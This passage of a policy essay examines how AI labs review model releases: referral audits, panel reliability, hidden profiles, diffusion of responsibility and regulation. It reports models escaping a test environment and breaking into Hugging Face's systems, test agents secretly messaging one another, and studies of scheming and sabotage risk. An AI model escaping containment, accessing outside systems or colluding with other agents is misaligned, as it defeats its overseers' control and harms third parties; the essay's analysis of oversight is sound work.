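The framework's wording partly supports each side. Its description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the list of safeguards beside it has no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also rated High. That entry would be partly redundant if a High rating for cybersecurity were enough by itself, which supports OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous.

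Under the critics' reading, OpenAI needed stronger protections before using the model widely, whereas its own reading allowed it to go ahead. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because the model had passed all three hacking tests and the company could not rule out the danger. For autonomy, it had no robust test or threshold, so it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and accepted the absence of demonstrated autonomy as sufficient. OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in multi-stage attack scenarios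 run by Irregular, a security company. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have required the safeguards.

Sending more cases to the Safety Advisory Group would not have prevented this dispute, because the group took part in the decision. A lab could avoid a similar dispute by applying the stricter reading of an unclear rule until it formally changes the wording. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

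California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI's later legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, largely covers models deployed externally. The disputed safeguards concerned internal use, so a similar case might now be harder to bring under SB 53.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its newer models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it five months earlier, but it shows how soon a lab may need a test for long-range autonomy that it doesn't yet have.

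Critics also argued that the newer models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by finding working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Johnston thought the incident met this definition on a plain reading but accepted that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models qualified and pointed to a review in progress. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical that September, its framework still contained no safeguards for that level.

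### Checking the cases that nobody referred

A central body can look for dangerous cases that its referral rule missed by auditing a random sample of the cases that teams kept. Suppose the rule refers 40 of a lab's 200 cases, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. That leaves 2 dangerous cases among the other 160. If the body audits 16 of those 160 cases, it has only about a 19 percent chance of including either dangerous one. It would need to audit 47 for an even chance.

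One year's clean audit is therefore weak evidence that no cases were missed, although a lab can learn more by using better statistical methods and several years of results. Audits also give teams a reason to describe their projects accurately, since someone outside the team might check any case. The panel can improve its chances of finding missed cases by adding cases that nearly met a trigger, as long as it keeps part of the sample random.

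The auditors should draw their sample from a record of everything that changed in the live system. A list of submitted forms would leave out changes that nobody thought to submit, and a list of prompt edits might have left out the update that altered Grok in July. Auditors also need to examine the product itself. If Meta's auditors checked the AI system's decisions only against the teams' answers, they would miss cases where a team had misdescribed its project.

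Giving every employee the right to refer a case takes less work than sending every case to the central body. If a rule passed on 80 percent of dangerous cases and employees referred 3 in 10 of those it missed, the central body would receive 86 percent, enough to make this approach better than sending it everything. Some referrals would be trivial, so one member of the central body might have to screen referrals.

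OpenAI's staff can already report breaches of the Preparedness Framework and request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A right of referral would go further by letting employees send an update they think is dangerous to the central body, even if they don't believe anyone has broken a rule. The central body would have to look at the case and reply.

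Employees can't be expected to understand everything they see. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were messaging one another, but the team did not understand what this meant. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. In that situation, a form for reporting only what the team had seen would have worked better than one for reporting which rule someone had broken.

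## Choosing the panel and how it decides

Even when a dangerous case reaches the central body, the decision may depend on who sits on the panel. English research ethics committees often disagree with each other about whether to refuse the same application, and AI researchers have tested their own reviewers for similar disagreement.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10 percent of submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

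NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent.

Much of this disagreement was harmless. When the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, 48 percent of the members' responses described the paper as borderline. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems.

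Reviewers could also ask for an ethics review of a paper, which is the part of the experiment most like a safety referral. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags contained some information, but not much.

The committees still agreed on about 96 percent of the papers, because nobody had ethical concerns about most of them. A high agreement rate could mislead a lab in the same way, since two panels that each blocked one case in 20 at random would agree on about 90 percent of cases.

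### Reliability and accuracy

Researchers usually avoid this problem by measuring *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases. If τ² is the variance due to the cases and σ² is the variance due to everything else, the reliability of one reviewer is

R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much reviewers agreed about papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. After adjusting for reviewers who were harsh or lenient with everyone, they put the variance in scores from opinions that a paper's reviewers shared at 1.28, and the variance from opinions particular to one reviewer at 1.27. Shared opinion therefore accounted for about half of the variation, a reliability of 0.50.

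Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reported a much worse result in their well-known study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 scientists assess 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality, but NIH had funded all 25 projects, either immediately or after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* that leaving out weak applications shrinks τ² and pushes reliability toward zero, even if reviewers can easily tell good from bad. When they included applications of every quality, reliability was above 0.6. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* also reports high agreement among experts judging applications for European Union research grants.

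A lab's central panel will probably be in the same position as Pier's reviewers, because a referral rule is supposed to keep easy cases away from it. Its members may therefore disagree often even if they are good at their job.

But high agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. If every member of a safety panel trusts the same flawed test, their shared mistake raises the panel's measured reliability. An auditor who saw only the scores could not tell that mistake from good judgement.

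### Looking for planted flaws

Measuring accuracy requires cases with known right answers. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) made 1,858 such cases by taking experiment designs from published machine learning papers and inserting one flaw into a copy of each. The typical edit changed 2 percent of the text. AI models then had to pick the sounder design in each pair, which they saw twice, with the order reversed the second time.

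The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly both times for 78 to 79 percent of the pairs of designs, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When models chose wrongly, they often favoured a flawed design because it looked more specific, open or conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked information into the experiment because the design disclosed the leak. A safety report that candidly describes a bad test could persuade a reviewer in the same way.

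These pairs were harder than average because the researchers had removed those that some models solved easily. Human checkers also judged about 14 percent of the pairs invalid, so a perfect score may be impossible. But the models had one large advantage because they were given pairs, while safety reviewers get a single document and don't know whether it contains a flaw.

Nobody seems to have run a similar test in which human panels look for planted flaws in AI safety cases. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The closest work is an outside review of a real safety case, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In that safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming,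 or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's document. They found that it did not define severe harm or make clear which tools the model would have. It limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind may have meant the document as research rather than as the basis for a release, which would excuse some of the gaps. Since nobody planted the flaws, we can't tell from the review how many the reviewers missed.

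### Facts that only one member knows

A lab puts several people on a panel partly because they know different things. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) studied whether groups use such knowledge. Participants had to choose the best candidate for student president, and the researchers controlled what each person knew about the candidates.

Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which a group can discover the better option only by pooling what its members know. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a group of three compares two candidates. The better candidate has four good points and the rival has three. Each member knows all three of the rival's good points but only two of the better candidate's, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else does, so each member alone prefers the rival.

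Groups chose the best candidate 83 percent of the time when every member had all the information, but rarely when the information was divided among them, even though together they had all the necessary facts (Collins, *Group deliberation*).

A release panel could easily face the same situation. Suppose all three reviewers have read three reassuring test results and one warning. One of them also knows that a contractor broke the filter last week, another that the biology test used old questions, and the third that staff have switched off some of the monitoring. Each reviewer knows of three reasons to release the model and two reasons not to, but together they know of four reasons not to.

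One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know (an invented figure), a panel of three has a 66 percent chance of hearing a fact they all know and a 30 percent chance of hearing a fact only one of them knows. In a panel of eight, the first chance rises to 94 percent and the second stays at 30 percent.

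A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues confirmed the pattern. As *Quality of group decisions by board members* summarises it, groups often fail to share their members' specialist information and tend to keep the option that most members preferred before the discussion. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups that shared more information performed better. Longer meetings do not solve this, because the groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only one member knew, as the British Psychological Society noted. In an experiment by Winquist and Larson (1998), the quality of decisions depended only on how much of this kind of information the group discussed.

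A panel that sees only the product team's summary is worse off, because no member knows what the team left out and no method of discussion can bring it up. Since the members have all read the same text, they will probably also agree and feel confident. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which AI reviewers who read only a research paper could not tell whether its results were invented.

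The panel should therefore get the raw test results and logs, and its members should be able to question the people who ran the tests. Besides reading the summary, each member could read one part of this material closely. This may also make members less inclined to rely on one another, as the experiments by Piezunka and Schilke suggested. Dividing the evidence deliberately creates hidden profiles, so the chair has to ask each member what they found before the general discussion starts.

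### How many members, and which ones

Averaging the scores of several reviewers cancels some of their individual quirks. If one reviewer has reliability R, the average of n independent reviewers has reliability nR / (1 + (n − 1)R). *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier grant studies in which R was between 0.17 and 0.37. At those values, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Three reviewers would reach only 0.38 to 0.64, and five 0.51 to about 0.75.

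Few labs can spare 15 specialists for one release, and a fact that only one person knows is less likely to get attention in a large meeting. A lab could instead collect written judgements from six or seven people and invite only three or four to the meeting, including anyone who raised a serious objection. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the numbers are a guess.

Choosing members who usually agree would be a mistake. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found slightly more disagreement among subject experts than among general panel members, and slightly less among reviewers of the same gender. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application. Only 3 percent came from stable habits of individual reviewers, so replacing the harshest or most lenient people would achieve little. Clearer criteria may help somewhat more, but the researchers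 expect only small gains.

A better approach is to choose members for what they know. The panel needs someone who understands each main danger, and someone who knows how the parts of the product fit together, since specialists tend to miss dangers that arise between teams. It also helps if members know each other's expertise, because they then share more of what only they know, according to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*.

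Labs must also choose between a permanent panel and a new one for each case. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a crime (*Group composition and decision making*). Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each person had different clues, groups of three acquaintances did best, as did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. A release panel is more like the second situation, which suggests having permanent members and a newcomer for each case. The newcomer may also question habits that the others no longer notice.

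### From private judgements to a verdict

Members should write down their judgements before they talk. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels with 42 experienced reviewers to assess overlapping sets of grant applications. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, discussion raised average agreement within a panel from 0.09 to 0.67 but lowered agreement between panels from 0.23 to −0.05. Each panel reached a consensus that the other panels did not share. The applications were mostly strong, which makes low agreement unsurprising but doesn't explain why discussion reduced agreement between panels.

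The transcripts show that a brief comment can change a panel's scores. In one case all three assigned reviewers announced a score of 4, on a scale where lower is better. The chair remarked that the group had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very favourable score, and all three changed to 5. The chair may well have been right, but the three apparently separate scores now reflected the chair's view. A chair who speaks last would have less influence.

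The written judgement should include a verdict, the strongest reason against release and any fact that colleagues may not know. PsyBlog reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. Barrett and colleagues also worked alone before they met, and they recommend that other reviewers do the same.

Discussion is still useful after reviewers have given separate ratings. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated studies separately and then agreed on a joint rating. In 21 of 27 cases, the joint rating matched the lowest of the three, and it was never more than one step higher. Probably one reviewer had noticed a flaw and convinced the others, although the group may have just deferred to its harshest member.

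How the chair words the question may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups overlook less of the information that only some members have if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. "What would have to be true for this model to cause severe harm, and have we checked it?" is therefore a better question than "Are we comfortable with this release?" A deadline has the opposite effect, since people in a hurry to finish focus more on what everyone knows, according to the University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias*. If possible, the panel should meet well before the planned launch.

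One member can be assigned to argue against release. Experiments have found that groups with such a devil's advocate make better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also have more personal conflict. Barrett and colleagues took this role when they tried to show that Gemini was unsafe. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two counterexamples: the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

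The panel should also test the advocate's arguments. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail, not that a saboteur could repeatedly evade them. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. An advocate needs time and access to the raw evidence, because someone working from the same summary as everyone else is unlikely to find a hidden fact.

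If a member still disagrees at the end, the panel should record why. There is little direct evidence that this improves decisions, but it takes almost no effort. A chief executive who hears only that the vote was five to one won't know that the dissenter was the panel's only biologist. A dissent is unlikely to change colleagues' minds. When NeurIPS committee members saw the other committee's reviews, only 7 percent of their responses favoured that committee's decision. Dissenters should therefore write for the person who makes the final decision, and name the failure they expect and the test that would settle the disagreement.

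Giving every reviewer a veto causes many false alarms, but a rule from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment could reduce them. The conference accepted a paper if either of two committees wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The organisers rejected four papers for such flaws. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal and jointly set conditions for acceptance.

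The panel should approve a release only if a majority favours it and nobody has identified a fatal flaw that remains unresolved. A reviewer who identifies a specific fatal flaw can then block approval until it is resolved, but one with only a vague worry just has a vote. Some real dangers start as vague worries, so any member should also be able to ask for another test.

### Anthropic's second written review

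A lab can also have a second group criticise the safety argument in writing. Anthropic (2025) did this with its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the chance that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside organisation, METR, reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews with it. The report's writers largely agreed with the reviews and saw many ways to improve the report and the safeguards, but they published without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

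A written critique has to be specific, and once it is public, managers can't quietly drop its objections. The internal team can also see more than most outsiders. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let the team and other technical staff read passages that it removed from the public version.

But neither critique shows whether a written review can stop a release. Opus 4 was already on sale, and Anthropic's policy did not require the pilot report. The company planned to publish the Opus 4.6 report shortly after that model's launch. In March, METR (2026) criticised that report's reasoning in several places and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results. A lab that wants such criticism to affect its decision needs it before launch.

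The two reviews of the pilot report were not fully independent either, because METR (2025) received a draft of the internal review. Sharing a draft saves work and may help the second group investigate further. It can also lead both groups to focus on the same problems, so the second group should list its own concerns before reading the first group's review.

### Are papers and releases too different to compare?

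Reviewers probably disagree more about research papers than about model releases. NeurIPS reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, and the conference rejects most papers, whereas safety reviewers judge whether a model meets a standard, and any number of models can pass.

Reviewers also agree more often about bad work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best. Cortes and Lawrence found that review scores predicted citation counts for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They concluded that the conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. If dangerous models resemble poor papers in this respect, a safety panel should do better than the NeurIPS figures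 suggest.

The resemblance is doubtful, however. A poor paper usually has visible weaknesses, whereas a dangerous model may arrive with a polished report and one bad test, more like the designs in *Tampered ML*. The most worrying NeurIPS results also had little to do with taste, since one committee missed a proof that was objectively incorrect. Hidden profiles appear when people choose candidates or identify suspects, so they don't depend on research papers. Many of the participants, though, were students with little at stake.

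The 23 percent disagreement rate therefore doesn't predict how often an AI lab's panels would disagree, but they would probably fail in the same ways the committees did. A lab can check by giving a few of its own cases to two panels that don't confer. Doing this for a tenth of all submissions added about 10 percent to the NeurIPS reviewers' workload.

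## Naming who answers for the decision

When a panel approves a model that turns out to be dangerous, each member can point out that the others agreed. Each may have reviewed the model less carefully before the vote because others were checking too. Psychologists call this loss of effort *diffusion of responsibility*. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, introduced the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of blaming anyone afterwards when many people each contributed a little.

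A lab can have unclear responsibility without reduced effort, or the reverse. Three reviewers may all work as hard as they would alone and still approve a dangerous model, with no one clearly at fault. Or a chief executive may formally answer for every release while the five specialists who prepared the evidence each do less because they count on the other four.

In the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility, published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom until one of them seemed to have a seizure. Participants who thought others were also listening were less likely to get help, and slower to do so, than those who thought they alone had heard. Studies of people who check things for a living, or in a simulated workplace, are a better guide here, because reading a safety report is not much like facing an emergency among strangers.

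### Two people watching one machine

Helene Cymek, of the Technical University of Berlin, has studied whether two people monitoring a machine notice more than one does. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 36 participants did three tasks resembling work in a chemical plant's control room. One was to cross-check a safety-critical automated process that rarely failed. Some participants were the only operator responsible, and others shared the job.

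Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, reported that people who shared the job of monitoring automation made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and detected 25 percent fewer failures. A team's combined results were no better than those of one person.

That is a surprisingly bad result. If a person working alone finds a share c of the failures, two people who each find 0.75c and err independently will together find 1 − (1 − 0.75c)², which is more than c unless c is at least 8/9. So either people working alone were already very good at the task, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain.

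The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. Each then did about as well as someone working alone, and teams found more than individuals did. Reviewers may slacken more because nobody will find out how well each of them checked than because they have colleagues.

Cymek later replaced the human partner with a robot. In *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Pinker describes how 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for faults such as bad welds, either alone or after a robot had checked them. According to the British Psychological Society, those who followed the robot looked less attentively, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suggested that they had looked at the components without consciously processing them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports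 that the volunteers knew someone was watching them, and that the researchers expect a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts. A lab that lets an AI system make the first pass, as Meta does, should expect something similar from the experts who check its work. Telling those experts they are responsible may not help much, since these volunteers already felt responsible.

### A second nurse at the bedside

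Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

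The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases, or 1 percent. In 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by stating the dose and asking for confirmation. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a required check, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a useful benefit remains possible.

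Optional checks did better. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those 416. Perhaps nurses ask for a check when they have a real doubt, and their colleagues take it seriously. Careful nurses may also ask more often and would have made fewer errors anyway. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

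Other hospital studies are only slightly more favourable to double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without, but the comparison's authors questioned whether the difference was clinically important. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked everything. It is hard to credit the checks for this difference, because units with no double-checking were not significantly worse than units that double-checked everything. Units also differ in how readily they report errors.

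A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons it covered did not establish whether the second check was independent. The hospital evidence is therefore mainly about weak second checks, and we can learn little from it about what good ones could achieve.

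A second signature on a release can easily become a weak check if the signer receives a report headed "below the High threshold", just as a nurse's double-check is weaker when the nurse has already heard the dose. The second signer, like the members of a panel, should reach a conclusion from the raw results before hearing anyone else's. This takes longer, but a lab has far fewer major releases to review than a hospital has doses to check.

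### How careless can three signers be?

Three independent signers match the running example's single reviewer, with a catch rate of 0.70, if each still catches about 0.33. In general, n signers match one reviewer with a catch rate of c when each catches a share

x = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For the same reviewer, the break-even rate is about 0.45 with two signers and 0.21 with five. (The figures in this section's examples are invented, except where they come from a named study.) With three signers, each could lose half of their catch rate and together they would still catch slightly more than one reviewer alone. A loss of 25 percent, as in Cymek's experiment, would leave each signer with a catch rate of 0.525 and the three together with 0.89.

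Breaking even on catches still leaves the lab worse off overall, because it pays for three reviews and gets more false alarms.

The formula also overstates how many dangers signers catch when they read one another's conclusions. Suppose the first reviewer relaxes slightly because two colleagues will follow, and catches 60 percent of the dangers instead of 70. If each colleague mostly confirms what is already on the page and catches only 10 percent of the remaining dangers, the three together catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 67.6 percent, which is less than the 70 percent one reviewer would catch working alone.

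### When extra safeguards lower safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. He wrote that each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, that guards might shirk because others were on duty, and that managers who felt safer might take greater risks.

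Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the argument about shirking depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried versions in which each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 or 5 percent of its current level. The table gives the whole force's effectiveness, calculated from these assumptions.

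| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15 percent each time | Lose 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the milder versions more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and presumably don't believe six guards are useless. But there was no public data on the size of the effect. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two, though a simulation's results depend on its designer's assumptions.

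Adding people can also make each person more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a larger force would be more likely to stand and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who might give in when opposing a launch alone may hold firm with one ally.

Sagan's point about greater risks is probably the most worrying for an AI lab, because safety can fall even when the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose a lab adds a reviewer and raises its catch rate from 0.70 to 0.85. With 10 dangerous proposals a year, misses fall from 3 to 1.5. If teams then become bolder because they trust the review, and submit 20 dangerous proposals, misses return to 3, even though the catch rate is still higher than before.

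### Teams and the centre relying on each other

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the idea that people's effort in a system with backups depends on how reliable they think the other parts are. In a lab, the product team may think the central panel will catch anything serious, while the panel assumes the team has run the basic tests. Suppose the team would catch 60 percent of dangers if no one reviewed the model after it, and the panel would catch 70 percent working alone. Together they should catch 88 percent. If each relies on the other, and the team's rate falls to 30 percent and the panel's to 50 percent, together they catch 65 percent, less than the 70 percent the panel would catch alone.

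The problem remains if a lab abolishes one of the two layers. Team sign-off often involves signatures from several teams, and each can assume that a danger is another team's responsibility. Members of a central committee can make the same assumption about one another, particularly when one of them is a well-known expert on the danger.

### What a name on the form can fix

Naming one approver for each release deals with the problem of many hands. Everyone knows beforehand whose decision it is, and an investigator knows whom to ask. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate already has this role, and Anthropic divides it between two officers. But naming an approver at the top gives the people below little reason to check harder, and they may even check less carefully because the decision clearly belongs to someone else.

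When each risk has its own owner, the person responsible is closer to the evidence. If one person answers for the biology tests and another for the filters, neither can assume that a colleague is checking the same thing. However, the lab loses the benefit of overlapping reviews, and no one will own the dangers that arise between parts of a system unless the lab appoints someone.

Signed statements work only if they describe what the signer did. The hospital's records could have shown a second check for nearly every dose that required one, even though 99 percent of those doses had no independent check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, similarly warns that a documented check may not have been attentive. A release statement should list the logs the signer read, the tests they repeated and the results they took on trust. If a signer writes "I accepted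 the biology score without reading the transcripts," the approver can see that the signature adds almost nothing on biology.

The robot experiment suggests that signing alone may not make people more attentive. Cymek's earlier result suggests that they also need individual feedback. A lab could repeat the checks described in a random sample of statements and tell each signer what they missed. Feedback has the best experimental support of all these remedies, but the evidence comes from people monitoring a machine, where right and wrong answers are clearer than in safety review.

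Protecting people who object helps their warnings reach managers, but that is not enough if managers can ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings had evidently reached people with power. A rule requiring an executive to answer each serious warning in writing, under their own name, would at least have made the warnings harder to ignore.

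A lab should name an approver, have risk owners sign specific statements, and recheck a sample. Naming people takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in the rechecks.

### Scapegoats and nervous approvers

Critics of named approvers worry that senior executives will set an impossible launch date, have a middle manager sign, and dismiss that manager when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to choose an approver who has the power to refuse, and to give them time and access to the evidence. The statements from risk owners also protect the approver, who can use them to show that a team left out a failed test.

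Naming one person does not have to excuse everyone else. Thompson wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they could have known, and rejected blaming only the official at the top or blaming the whole group equally. A lab can do the same, but only if it wrote down who did what before anything went wrong.

Excess caution is harder to avoid, because an approver gets the blame for a catastrophe but little credit for a useful launch. Suppose a lab considers releasing a dangerous model 50 times as bad as blocking a safe one. It should then block any model with more than a 1 in 51 (about 2 percent) chance of being dangerous. An approver who fears losing their career might act as if releasing a dangerous model were 500 times as bad, and block anything above 0.2 percent.

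That much caution may be welcome before a lab publishes a powerful model's weights, but it is wasteful for a change in a chatbot's tone. The lab could count unnecessary delays as well as missed risks when it judges an approver's work. It could also let the chief executive overrule a refusal, but only by signing as the approver.

### What outside rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on who is responsible. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in some other way. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

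The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to define who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, at every level of the organisation. The code separates oversight of the company's risk management, ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and assurance that the whole process works. It suggests that executives in charge of research or products own the risks their work creates, while an executive without those duties monitors how they manage them. The US Navy similarly separates submarine builders from the people who set and audit the standards. The code also covers resources for the people responsible and protection from retaliation for staff who raise concerns.

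OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility mostly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in Europe. The framework is more specific about who may propose changes to it, listing the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the general counsel and several others. A fuller internal version may name an owner for each risk, but outsiders can't tell.

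California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their internal governance controls, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law lets each company choose those controls. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. Because developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, their lawyers have a reason to keep the descriptions vague. A promise to have a named approver for every release is much easier to break than a promise of "internal governance practices".

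The law has firmer rules on objections. *SB 53* protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report serious dangers. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may fall outside that definition, so a lab would do well to extend the same protection to all its staff.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them. The companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work and that problems are fixed, an outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the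 other three layers. The internal teams are due by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Each of the four layers can rely on the other three, and the accord does not require a company to name the person who approves a release. The internal team's job has also become less clear since September. Under the accord, the team checks the controls, but the December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the team's purpose is to "monitor model safety". A company could satisfy that wording by renaming the staff who already run its tests, who would then be checking their own work. It should instead appoint people who don't run the controls, and name one of them to answer for each check.

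## Giving the review the power to stop a release

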